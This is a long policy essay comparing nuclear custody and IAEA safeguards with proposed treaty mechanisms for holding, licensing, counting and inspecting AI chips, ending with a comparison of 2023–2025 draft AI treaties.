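The IAEA once took custody of a country's weapons-usable nuclear material, but the country had just lost a war. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) set the terms of the ceasefire after a coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Its preamble cites reports that Iraq had tried to acquire material for a nuclear weapons programme, in breach of its treaty obligations. The resolution required Iraq to declare all its weapons-usable nuclear material and place it under the IAEA's exclusive control, "for custody and removal". Iraq accepted these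 terms while under sanctions.

The material was mostly highly enriched uranium in fuel for research reactors. The IAEA shipped it to Russia, and the last of it left Iraq in February 1994. The resolution included no procedure for Iraq to ask for it back, so there was never an argument over its return like the one experts later failed to settle for plutonium.

Removing this fuel from Iraq would have prevented the country from trying to use it in a bomb. IAEA inspectors had been checking the fuel regularly before the Gulf War, but Iraq later admitted that in 1990, after invading Kuwait, it had begun a crash programme to extract the uranium and build a bomb before the inspectors noticed.

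The IAEA left Iraq's natural and low-enriched uranium in the country, under seal in a store near Baghdad. The seals depended on guards to keep people out, and when the government fell in April 2003, the guards left and looters broke in. An IAEA team sent that June accounted for nearly all the uranium.

### Iran's stored centrifuges

In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to cut the number of installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000. Iran kept the surplus machines, and its workers moved them into an underground hall at Natanz, the country's main enrichment site. The IAEA monitored them with seals and cameras, and Iran could take one out only to replace a machine that had failed.

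This arrangement doesn't quite pass the four-question test for custody, although it looks like custody and is fairly often described that way. Iran owned the machines and kept them in an Iranian building behind Iranian guards. The deal specified when a machine could be removed, but the IAEA had no means of preventing Iran from removing one at other times. An inspector can tell from a broken seal that someone has been inside, and can then report it. That is the safeguards model applied to equipment that was switched off. The arrangement would have been custody if the IAEA had held the only keys, or if Iran had needed its approval to remove each machine.

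The United States left the deal in May 2018. Iran began exceeding the limits the following year and over time put many of the stored machines back into use, including the more advanced ones. In February 2021 it stopped the extra monitoring that the deal required, and in June 2022 it removed the remaining cameras. The IAEA could no longer say how many centrifuges Iran had or where they all were.

Israel and the United States bombed Natanz and other nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA's director general thought it very likely that the centrifuges running at Natanz were badly damaged or destroyed, but his inspectors couldn't check. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA that July. Inspectors later returned to some sites that had not been bombed, but at the end of 2025 Iran was still keeping them out of the bombed enrichment plants. When they return, they will have to count the centrifuges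 from scratch, because the unbroken record ended in 2021.

Under the same deal, Iran stored centrifuges at home but shipped more than 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia in December 2015, in exchange for natural uranium. When the deal collapsed, Iran could reopen the hall at Natanz but could not get the shipment back, so it had to enrich more. It did so within a few years, partly with the stored centrifuges, and by June 2025 it had over 400 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. Storing equipment at home delayed Iran very little, and much less than sending material abroad did.

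### Where the agency could keep the chips

An agency could hold chips in four main ways, which differ in what a host state would have to do to use the chips despite the agency's custody.

| Arrangement | Who has possession | Who can refuse a use | What the host must do to use the chips anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered-off storage | Agency | Agency | Enter the store, install the chips, connect them |
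| Agency-run data centre | Agency | Agency | Expel the staff and take over working machines |
| Agency-run data centre in a third country | Agency | Agency | The same, but the owner's government is no longer the host |
| Multi-party licence | Owner | Each licensor, or a set number of them | Defeat a lock inside every chip |

**Powered-off storage** is the easiest arrangement to check. Staff count the chips, compare serial numbers with the register and lock the door. An AI chip's working memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so the agency learns very little about what the owner was doing with it.

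Storing chips is expensive because they earn nothing while they go out of date. The 100,000 chips in the running example would lose about $625 million of value a year in storage. Storage therefore suits chips that the treaty has made surplus, but there may be few of these, because chips barred from training large models can still run existing ones for paying customers.

Custody also may not delay a host state for long if it seizes the chips. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said that it had begun training at its 100,000-chip site in Memphis 19 days after the first rack of machines arrived. A state with a powered building ready could perhaps start as quickly with chips from a warehouse next door. A smaller number of stolen chips would take less time to set up. A thousand H100s, enough to complete a forbidden training run in 12 days, fit into 125 standard servers. The agency could lengthen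 the delay by keeping the networking equipment in another country, since chips without it can't work together on a large job.

An agency-run data centre avoids most of the waste. The agency holds the keys and controls the power and the network, and the owner works remotely, like any cloud customer. The agency can cut off an owner without sending anyone to the owner's premises.

Controlling the wiring between chips also helps the agency limit large training runs. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's answers, but not the much larger flow of data that groups must exchange to train one model together. They think this needs only minor changes to existing technology.

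Restricting communication between groups of chips isn't sufficient to enforce a limit as low as the MIRI agreement's 10²⁴ FLOP. A single group of 128 H100s could reach that in about three months without exchanging any data with other groups. The agency would also have to use smaller groups or limit how long each one works on the same job.

The weakness is that a host state that seized this data centre would get machines that are already running. The example site could finish a forbidden run in under three hours. International guards could raise the alarm and perhaps cut the power, but they could not hold off an army.

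**Siting the chips in a third country** puts them within reach of the host's soldiers rather than the owner's. Japan has been in a similar position with plutonium for decades. Its power companies sent used fuel to Britain and France for reprocessing, and at the end of 2016 other states held 37 of Japan's 47 tonnes of separated plutonium, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Japan could not have made bombs with the plutonium held abroad unless the holders returned it. The custodians, however, were governments and commercial plants, not an international agency. The centre suggests transferring such holdings to an international storage scheme.

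Hosting the chips in a third country moves the temptation to take them from the owner's government to the host's. The nuclear answer was to spread material among hosts so that none had much. But if ten countries each hosted a tenth of the 15 million H100-equivalents counted in January 2026, any one of them could complete 10²⁴ FLOP in about 11 minutes. Dispersal would help stop one host from getting far ahead of the others, but each would still have enough chips to do a dangerous amount of computation.

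Moving working data centres abroad would also be slow and very unpopular with the countries losing them. Sending new chips straight from the factory to the agreed host would be easier. A treaty can instead leave chips where they are and require a transfer only when a state withdraws, as the MIRI agreement does.

### A licence that several parties must renew

The remaining option is to leave the chips in the owner's building and give the agency control through the chips themselves. In a multi-party licence scheme, the manufacturer would build each chip to run only while it had a current licence.

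Suppose the licensors are the United States, China and an international agency. Each has a secret key for signing messages, and the chip contains the matching public keys, which let it check signatures but not forge them. The chip also has a meter that counts down as it runs. To renew the licence, each licensor signs a message that identifies the chip and allows it, say, another week. The message includes a number that the chip accepts only once, so nobody can reuse an old licence. If all three signatures are valid, the meter resets. Otherwise it runs down to zero, and the chip stops or slows to a small fraction of its normal speed.

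This transfers only one of the four powers, deciding each use, and does so crudely. The firm keeps title and possession. The licensors can refuse to let the chip run but cannot see what it is running, so they still need inspectors to tell them when to refuse. In a more precise version, the chip would run only programs the licensors had signed. This would let them control particular jobs, but they would have to approve every software update, and the owner would have to let them examine its code or accept some check that kept the code secret.

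The drafter has to choose how many signatures a renewal needs. If it needs all three, any one licensor can switch off everyone's chips. If it needs two, neither the United States nor China can switch off the other's chips alone, but either can keep its own running indefinitely by persuading the agency to sign. In general, a chip that needs *k* of *n* signatures stops only if at least *n* − *k* + 1 licensors refuse.

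The length of the licence matters just as much, because a state that seizes a data centre can use the chips until the current licences run out. With weekly licences, 1,000 H100s would stop a little over halfway through a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, but 100,000 could complete about 60 such runs. To prevent the larger data centre from completing even one, licences would have to last less than three hours. A brief fault in the renewal system would then shut down every hospital and bank that depended on the machines. Weekly licences would be tolerable only if something else kept the chips from working together in large numbers.

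With *remote deactivation*, a chip runs until it receives an order to stop. Owners would prefer this to a licence because a broken connection doesn't interrupt their work, but a state can keep its chips running by unplugging the network cable. A treaty that is supposed to survive the host state seizing the chips therefore needs licences, because disconnected chips then stop when their licence runs out.

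A *mutual off-switch* is an arrangement in which each of two rivals can stop the other's chips. The three-signature licence above is one way to build it. It is attractive because neither side could race ahead while the other stood still. But each side could also shut down much of the other's economy during an unrelated dispute, and each would have a strong motive to bypass the lock before that happened.

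### How close the hardware is

*Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 report by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that robust on-chip mechanisms would take two to five years to develop. They would therefore be ready at the start of 2026 at the earliest.

Later that year Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the methods in their survey still needed years of research and development. They were more hopeful about the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), a secure processor that sits beside the AI chip and can control, for example, which other chips it communicates with. A protective case might destroy the chip if someone tried to open the case. They thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

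The earliest dates in both estimates have more or less arrived, but no manufacturer appears to sell an AI chip that needs several governments' signatures to keep running. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty of November 2025 still treats tamper-resistant mechanisms as something for the parties to develop, and gives inspectors continuing physical access to the chips in the meantime.

Some of the components exist. Nvidia's recent chips can run programs in a protected mode that hides data from whoever operates the machine, and can produce a signed statement that they are doing so. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software to help customers work out which country their chips are in. That software helps with checking, but it doesn't let anyone block a use of the chips.

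The components are also weaker than a treaty would need. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. With less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory, they extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors and used them to undermine Nvidia's signed statements. The attack requires physical access to the machine. Under a licence scheme the likely attacker is the state that controls the building, so it would have that access, whereas a cloud company can reasonably hope to keep attackers out.

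A licence scheme also raises the question of who makes the lock. In the summer of 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied having any and published a statement opposing kill switches on principle, arguing that hackers would exploit them. Under a licence scheme, China would have to deliberately accept something like the feature it complained about. It would want to examine the design and take apart a random sample of finished chips, and the United States would want to do the same with Huawei's.

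Even a perfect lock built into new chips would not control the millions already in use without one. If owners replace a fifth of their chips each year, it would take five years from the first sale of locked chips to replace all the unlocked ones. A treaty signed soon would have to rely on buildings, keys and guards, and could relax these controls as locked chips came into use.

### What owners would object to

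Owners would worry first about secrecy, since an agency-run building would let in staff from rival countries, just as agency ownership would. The usual reply, to encrypt everything and use the chips' protected mode, would probably be good enough against a curious employee but probably not against an intelligence service with someone on the staff. Scher and Thiergart themselves warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states, and they call computing infrastructure that all sides trust "a tall order". An owner with very sensitive work would be better off with powered-off storage or a licence, since neither requires strangers to handle a running machine.

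Lost use is easier to deal with, at least in principle. The treaty can make permission the default, so that a customer who wants to run an existing model gets an answer in minutes and only large training jobs wait for a decision. It also has to specify what happens if the agency doesn't answer. If silence counts as consent, a government can get what it wants by delaying the agency's decision, but if silence counts as refusal, an understaffed agency can stop lawful businesses without deciding to. Silence should probably count as consent for small jobs and refusal for large ones.

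The hardest objection, which also troubled the plutonium talks, is that owners may not trust the custodian. A country that places its chips in an agency's custody has to believe that the agency won't withhold them under pressure from its most powerful members. Countries with few chips and no factories have the most reason to worry, because they can't replace what the agency refuses to release. The IAEA's Statute partly addresses the related fear that the custodian will be careless or corrupt. It requires the Agency's inspectors to examine the Agency's own operations, including whether it is protecting the material in its custody against military use. But those inspectors work for the organisation they are examining, and the provision doesn't help an owner get its property back.

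A chip treaty could do better by listing the only grounds on which the agency may refuse a release, setting a deadline and letting the owner appeal to a panel that the agency doesn't appoint. Each of these terms would make custody easier to accept, but would also give a government planning to cheat a more dependable way to get its chips. The agency would therefore need to get good evidence quickly of what the chips had been doing.

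## Inspecting chips that stay in national hands

Under the safeguards model, the agency only collects evidence, and governments must decide how to respond. The 1946 board thought this too weak a basis for controlling uranium, but most countries have since accepted it, and the IAEA has decades of experience with it.

### How nuclear safeguards work

The procedure comes from the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), a template for countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without having nuclear weapons. The state declares all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities and describes the facilities that hold it. To account for this material, the state divides its facilities into areas, records what enters and leaves each one, and takes regular inventories. If an area began the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, received 20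 and shipped 30, it should contain 90, and any shortfall is called *material unaccounted for*.

IAEA inspectors check accounting records and take their own measurements. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record who has been near it. The state can object to individual inspectors, but if it keeps rejecting them, the matter goes to the agency's board.

When the figures don't add up, the state gets a chance to explain. If its explanation fails, the board can report the state to the UN Security Council because the agency can't verify that it hasn't *diverted* material, meaning moved it from peaceful use to weapons or to some unknown purpose. The board doesn't have to prove that diversion happened.

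According to the template, the aim of these safeguards is "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a *significant quantity* as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a bomb can't be ruled out. It sets this at 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, at an amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

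Whether detection is *timely* depends on how fast a state could turn the material into metal bomb parts, assuming it had already built and tested everything else. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days starting from plutonium metal, one to three months from spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months from low-enriched uranium. Inspectors therefore need to check separated plutonium much more often than fresh reactor fuel. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group proposed such values in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements.

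This procedure does not physically stop a state from taking the material. The IAEA describes safeguards as a warning system that also deters diversion, because a state that tries it risks early detection. The IAEA acknowledges in its glossary that absolute assurance is impossible and that nobody can really quantify the deterrence.

The system failed badly in Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the country ran a large secret programme to enrich uranium while inspectors were finding its declared material in order. Some of the work took place in other buildings on a site they were visiting. The template had always covered all of a country's nuclear material, but in practice the inspectors had concentrated on what states declared, so they could confirm that a declaration was correct without knowing whether it was complete.

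The IAEA adopted the Model Additional Protocol in 1997 to fill this gap. A state that accepts it also reports on its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts, and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site, sometimes at two hours' notice. They can also visit places the state never declared and wipe surfaces to check for traces of uranium or plutonium.

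The United States and China, which have the most chips, have never accepted full international inspection of their nuclear plants. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA's conclusions for them and the NPT's three other nuclear-weapon states covered only material in selected facilities. These states list facilities for inspection, the IAEA chooses from the list, and the states can later withdraw material from safeguards. Under a chip treaty, the United States and China would have to open their data centres much further than they have opened their nuclear plants. Both already admit international inspectors to their chemical industries, so they have some experience with international inspection.

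### Counting the chips

Inspectors can count chips much as they count uranium, and probably more easily, because each chip is a single object with a serial number. Plutonium in a processing plant is harder to count because it sticks to the pipes.

The MIRI agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would give each party 120 days to submit a register of its covered chip clusters to the treaty's agency, the Coalition Technical Body. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. The party would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until the agency certified their destruction, so that an owner could not keep working chips off the register by reporting them as scrap.

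Scher and colleagues want monitors to start counting new chips in the factory and follow each one through fabrication of the processor and its memory, packaging, testing and assembly, until it is installed in a declared cluster. A factory that the agency can't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Nuclear safeguards start later in the supply chain, because the IAEA's template exempts mining and ore processing.

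At the data centre, inspectors would compare serial numbers with the register and use cameras and gate checks to find out whether chips had left since the last count. The precedent for gate checks is a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which allowed American and Soviet inspectors to weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles leaving designated missile plants. Chip inspectors would have to check people as well as vehicles because an H100, unlike a missile, fits in a rucksack.

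The IAEA's glossary lists ways a state can deceive inspectors who are counting its nuclear material, and several would work with chips. A state can borrow material from another facility during an inspection, or replace fuel with dummies. Similarly, a chip owner could move servers from site to site ahead of the inspectors, or put old chips in new cases. Inspectors could detect the moved servers by counting several sites on the same day, and the old chips by running a speed test on a sample.

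Chips could also help to prove where they are. In a scheme that Scher and Thiergart describe, the chip answers signed messages from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a millisecond must come from within 150 kilometres of the server. But an owner who extracted the chip's secret key could move the chip elsewhere and leave another device in the building to answer the messages. Physical inspection doesn't have this weakness and could begin at once.

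### Why sixteen chips

The MIRI agreement does not restrict training runs below 10²² FLOP, requires developers to report and get approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and bans larger ones. It limits unmonitored clusters to 16 H100-equivalents, based on how long a cluster of that size would take to reach each threshold.

An H100 can perform at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. At 50 per cent utilisation, 16 of them perform:

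16 × (1.979 × 10¹⁵) × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

- 10²² FLOP takes about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.
- 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 63 million seconds, or two years.

With 16-bit numbers and the same utilisation, both times would double. Scher and colleagues also like the limit because very few individuals own $500,000 worth of chips. They describe their numbers as best guesses and think the limit may have to drop to eight.

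The limit would have to drop much further if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, keeping the same two-year delay after *t* years would require a limit of 16 ÷ 3ᵗ chips.

| Years from now | FLOP needed to match a 10²⁴ run today | Time on 16 H100s | Limit that preserves the two-year delay |
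|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 16 chips |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months | 5.3 chips |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days | 1.8 chips |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days | 0.6 of a chip |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days | 0.2 of a chip |

After two and a half years the limit would be a single H100, and soon after that it would cover ordinary gaming computers. In a little over four years, a developer could match a model that is forbidden today using less than 10²² FLOP, and wouldn't have to report it to anyone.

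Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the 2017 design behind most current language models, cut computing needs by a factor of 7.2, according to the same research. Another jump of that size would reduce the two years to about 100 days.

This is why the MIRI agreement also restricts research into better training methods. The restriction would need to work very well, because even if progress slowed to a factor of 1.5 a year, the limit would fall from 16 chips to one within seven years. The agreement therefore needs a quick way to change the limit. The agency's head can change it immediately where delay would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China, the first members of the Executive Council, approve it. Each cut would bring a new group of owners under the agreement, starting with university laboratories that have one or two servers.

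### What a full count leaves out

An inspector can establish that none of the plutonium is in a bomb by finding all of it in its containers. Counting chips isn't enough to establish how they have been used, because an inspector could find all 100,000 in their racks and still not know what they computed the night before.

The closest nuclear comparison is what the IAEA calls *misuse*, such as putting undeclared uranium into a declared reactor to make plutonium. Someone has to move that uranium in and the plutonium out, whereas misusing a chip takes only different software and produces a file that people can copy.

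Inspectors therefore have to account for chip-time as well as chips. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 32 chip-years, or about 280,000 chip-hours, which is the treaty's nearest equivalent to a "significant quantity" in nuclear safeguards. The site with 100,000 chips can complete such a run in under three hours. Monthly visits may be frequent enough to catch a state diverting spent fuel, but at a large data centre inspectors could arrive weeks after the run had finished. For this reason, Article VII of the MIRI agreement requires continuous verification on site and lists methods that the agency can add to.

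| Article VII method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors in person | Whether anyone has added, moved or rewired machines | Nobody can see a program by looking at a rack |
| Tamper-proof cameras | Who has touched the machines between checks | Blind to software |
| Measuring power, heat and network traffic | How busy the chips are and how much data they exchange | An operator may be able to disguise training as other work |
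| Mechanisms on the chip | What the chip is running, or whether it may run | Not yet secure against states |
| Declarations of workloads | What the operator claims each chip did | The operator can lie |
| Rerunning declared workloads | Whether the claims are true | Needs computers that both sides trust |

Some of this is routine in other industries. The American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant, and the IAEA has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in place around the world.

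Power readings reveal little about customers, which makes them attractive, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that they alone could distinguish training from other work if a state were trying to disguise it. They are more hopeful if inspectors can briefly see the code, because inspectors could then record the power readings that each kind of job produces. Network traffic is a better clue, since training needs much more of it than other work does. Article VII also allows the agency to make forbidden jobs impractical by restricting the connections between chips, their speed, or the numerical precision of their arithmetic.

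### Auditing the work

Scher and Thiergart call the overall approach *compute accounting*. The operator logs what its chips did, and inspectors check the log. The operator must then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

This is demanding for a large site. The 100,000 chips in the running example supply 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, of which a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only 0.13 per cent. Breakdowns and quiet periods could easily account for more than that. An operator could also run the job on 130 chips for the whole quarter. With their share of the cooling, those chips would draw about 260 kilowatts of the site's 200 megawatts, too little to notice on the main meter, so inspectors would need meters on individual racks.

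Big nuclear plants have a similar problem. At a plant that processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1 per cent measurement error amounts to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Larger training runs are easier to detect, though. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use 13 per cent of the data centre's computing capacity for the quarter.

Rerunning workloads allows a finer check. While a job runs, the operator saves the program, its inputs and periodic snapshots of the results. It gives the agency a digital fingerprint of each record, which reveals nothing about the contents but would expose any later change. Inspectors then choose a stretch of the log at random, run the program from one snapshot, and see whether they arrive at the next. They don't need to rerun much. If a fraction *f* of the log is false and they rerun *n* randomly chosen pieces, the chance of hitting at least one false piece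 is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a forbidden run fills 0.13 per cent of the log, inspectors can have a 95 per cent chance of catching it by rerunning about 2,300 chip-hours, roughly a thousandth of one per cent of the quarter's work. In practice they would have to rerun more, because chips on a large job depend on each other's results and would have to be rerun in groups. The formula also assumes that a false entry always fails the check and that chips logged as idle really were idle, so inspectors still need the rack meters.

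Even an honest entry can fail, because the same program on the same chip doesn't always produce the same answer. Chips round off numbers as they add them, so the result can depend on the order of addition, which can change with the load on the machine. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked a model the same question 1,000 times with deliberate randomness switched off, and got 80 different answers. After its engineers rewrote the routines to keep the order of the arithmetic fixed, all 1,000 answers matched, though the model ran more slowly.

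*DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) tolerates the rounding differences instead. It compares a model's output with what a trusted copy would have produced from the same random seed. With about 300 tokens (fragments of words) of output, this method could almost always detect when somebody had substituted a heavily compressed version of the model.

These results are encouraging for checking chips that run finished models. That is most of what declared chips would be doing, and it is the obvious cover for a forbidden training run. The results are much weaker evidence that the checks would work against a government that controls the building and has months to prepare a false log.

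Under Article VII, if the available methods aren't good enough, the owner must power the chips off, and inspectors or instruments then confirm that they stay off. This puts the burden on the owner and is tougher than nuclear practice, in which the IAEA's board would report the problem and the reactor could keep running. It is probably the most important provision in the article, since so many of the methods are still immature. A strict agency might begin by ordering much of the world's AI switched off, and its members would press it to be less strict.

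Governments must still act on what they detect. The MIRI agreement gives a party 36 hours to acknowledge another's concern and five days to clarify, by which time 10,000 chips could have finished a run at the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP several times over. This is less alarming than it sounds because the limit is low, and developers had already trained models with more computing than that by 2025. A run a thousand times larger would occupy 100,000 chips for nearly four months, so other governments could respond before it finished.

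### Finding chips that nobody declared

A government that wanted to cheat might prefer Iraq's method and keep some of its chips off the register. Scher and colleagues estimate how hard clusters of each size would be to find, and by when authorities should have registered them:

| H100-equivalents in one place | Difficulty of finding them | Target date for registration | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
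| 100,000 | Easy | Day 1 | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Possibly quite difficult | Day 100 | 4 months |
| 16 | Likely to be challenging | Year 2 | 2 years |

For clusters of 1,000 chips or fewer, the authorities would register each size at about the time a cluster of that size could finish a forbidden run begun on the first day. That leaves almost no room for delay, and the dates are estimates rather than the results of a trial search. The notes to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies also consider a slower timetable, with 10 days for sites above 100,000 chips and another 30 for those above 10,000, but warn that working in stages would give states more opportunities to hide chips.

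Satellites can find the largest sites. A data centre with more than 10,000 chips usually has its own electrical substation and gives off a lot of heat. One with hundreds of thousands uses as much power as a small city and needs large transmission lines. Aluminium smelters need such lines too, so inspectors might have to visit every smelter to check that none has become a data centre.

A cluster of 1,000 chips would draw only about 2 megawatts, which is normal for a factory. Investigators would have to find it through sales records, interviews with the technicians who build data centres, undercover purchases and whistleblowers. A national police force can do most of this easily if its government wants the chips found. But if the government is hiding them, foreign inspectors have only purchase records, their own intelligence services and whoever is willing to talk.

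Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracing chips than into looking for the buildings that house them. With better *distributed training*, in which separate sites train one model together, a state could split a forbidden training run across many sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. The chips must still have come from one of a few factories, although smuggling has already broken the trail for many of them.

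A party that suspects a site can request a *challenge inspection*. If the Executive Council approves, the host has 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and in the meantime officials from another party may search people and vehicles leaving the site. Each party must accept up to 20 of these inspections a year.

The weak point is that the council must approve inspections by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Blocking one would make that country look guilty, and the other could still use its spies and satellites.

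Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. This rule is better, and a chip treaty should probably copy it, though states may still not use their right to request inspections. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

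### Trade secrets and military sites

Under the IAEA's template, the agency can ask only for the information it needs. It must be willing to study especially sensitive designs on the state's own premises, and it may not pass what it learns to other states.

The MIRI agreement has similar rules for inspectors, who may not remove data or storage devices from a training facility. But the agency must pass everything it receives or generates, unfiltered, to the United States and China. For a reportable training run, the developer must show the agency all its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run. An American company could therefore end up showing its methods to the Chinese government, and a Chinese company could end up showing its methods to the American government.

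Scher and colleagues give the two governments all the evidence because they expect both to insist on checking for themselves. This means companies have to trust a rival government. A drafter could instead have the agency share only its conclusions and release the evidence when somebody disputes one, but the two governments would then have to trust the agency.

Technical methods could ease this conflict. Rerunning a job in a data centre that both sides trust would let inspectors confirm the result without taking the model or its users' conversations. The two sides would first have to agree on who builds the data centre and how to prove that it doesn't leak data.

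Military sites are even harder to inspect. The IAEA's template safeguards agreement lets a state take nuclear material out of safeguards for a permitted military use, such as submarine fuel. The agency learns how much material is involved but nothing classified about the activity. The same exemption for chips would defeat the purpose of the treaty, because a government could move 100,000 of them to an army base and train any model it wanted.

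The MIRI agreement keeps military and intelligence clusters under verification but allows different methods for them. A sensitive site might have more automatic instruments, fewer foreign visitors and stricter rules for them. The agency could, for instance, slow the connections between chips and meter the electricity from outside the site. Scher and colleagues admit that other parties may think this unfair. Those parties would also get the weakest evidence from the sites they had most reason to suspect.

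If a military refuses even that, the parties could allow it a small fixed number of uninspected chips. This would weaken enforcement, because a secret site with 1,000 H100s could easily break the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take the same site 32 years, although better algorithms would let it train an equally capable model sooner.

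## Classifying the treaty drafts of 2023–2025

Researchers and campaigners have written every treaty draft on AI chips so far. As of early October 2026, no government appears to have published a text on who should possess the chips.

Three of the drafts are full treaty texts with numbered articles, so a reader can apply the four questions to each clause. The first is Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). The second is the book draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (2025), from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The third is the MIRI agreement, which reuses much of the book draft's wording but assigns inspections to different people. Scher and colleagues published it in November 2025 and again in a conference's proceedings in July 2026. Most of the other proposals are policy papers that outline an institution without drafting its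 clauses.

None of the three treaties gives an international body ownership or possession of the chips. Most of their clauses follow the safeguards model. The book draft and the MIRI agreement add custody for medium-sized training runs by requiring developers to get outside approval before starting them.

| Power | Miotti's treaty (2023) | Book draft (2025) | MIRI agreement (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
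| Holding title | Owners; no clause | Owners; the agency authorises sales (VI) | Owners (D.2); the Coalition Technical Body authorises sales (VI.4) |
| Having physical possession | Owners; no clause | Owners, or whoever runs the declared facility (V) | Owners, or whoever runs the declared facility (V.1, D.2) |
| Deciding each use | Owners, under national regulation (II.2) and a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP (II.1, II.3) | Owners for most uses; the agency for training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP (IV) | Owners for most uses; American and Chinese inspectors for training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP (IV.2) |
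| Checking use | States report (V.2); inspectors left to negotiation (V.4, VI.1) | The agency (V, VII, X) | The parties, coordinated by the Coalition Technical Body (V.1, VII.1, X.1) |

### A treaty that leaves its inspectors for later

Miotti's treaty would ban AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and have governments regulate those above 10²¹. Under Article V, each state reports the amount and location of its large concentrations of "advanced hardware". The reporting system must make it possible to verify what the declared facilities are doing and to detect secret ones.

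Miotti's treaty gives no outsider the right to check the chips. States promise only to negotiate in good faith over access for independent evaluators and over an agency to verify compliance. The nuclear powers made a similar promise about disarmament in Article VI of the NPT, and more than fifty years later they still have nuclear weapons. The treaty therefore follows the safeguards model only if the later negotiations succeed.

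The treaty's definition of FLOP would also cause trouble. It counts only 32-bit operations, but developers mostly train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a company could argue that its largest run contained hardly any FLOP. The MIRI agreement avoids this problem by counting all operations in whatever format the developer uses, or their 16-bit equivalent if that is higher.

The other problem is the term "advanced hardware", which Miotti defines as chips that can be used to build a system above the 10²¹ threshold. One H100 running at half its 8-bit speed could do 10²¹ operations in 12 days. A slower chip would take longer, so almost any modern graphics card qualifies. The duty to report then depends entirely on the phrase "large concentrations", which Miotti does not quantify.

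Miotti's treaty is stricter on finished models than the later drafts. It bans possessing and using a system above the threshold as well as developing one. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 there were already 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP, some of which anyone can download. Their agreement lets people keep running these models and forbids only further training above 10²³ FLOP. The difference matters to chip owners because running existing models is most of what a treaty would still allow them to do.

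Miotti's agency would also do its own research on very powerful AI, so it would need chips. The article describing the agency leaves open whether it would buy them, rent them or borrow them from its members. That omission hardly matters in a promise to negotiate, but the negotiators would have to settle the question.

### Moving chips without changing their owner

Article V is nearly the same in the book draft and the MIRI agreement. Each party has 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find every covered chip cluster on its territory, enter it in the register, and move it into a declared facility if it isn't already in one. Inspectors should be able to reach each facility within about 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. The parties should also try to keep AI chips apart from ordinary computers, because mixing them would make the chips' use harder to verify.

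A party may not break up a cluster to get below the limit. A company with 160 H100s, for example, can't avoid registration by putting 16 in each of ten offices. Smaller sets of chips may stay where they are, as long as nobody networks them into a larger cluster, rotates them between sites to avoid monitoring or uses them for forbidden training.

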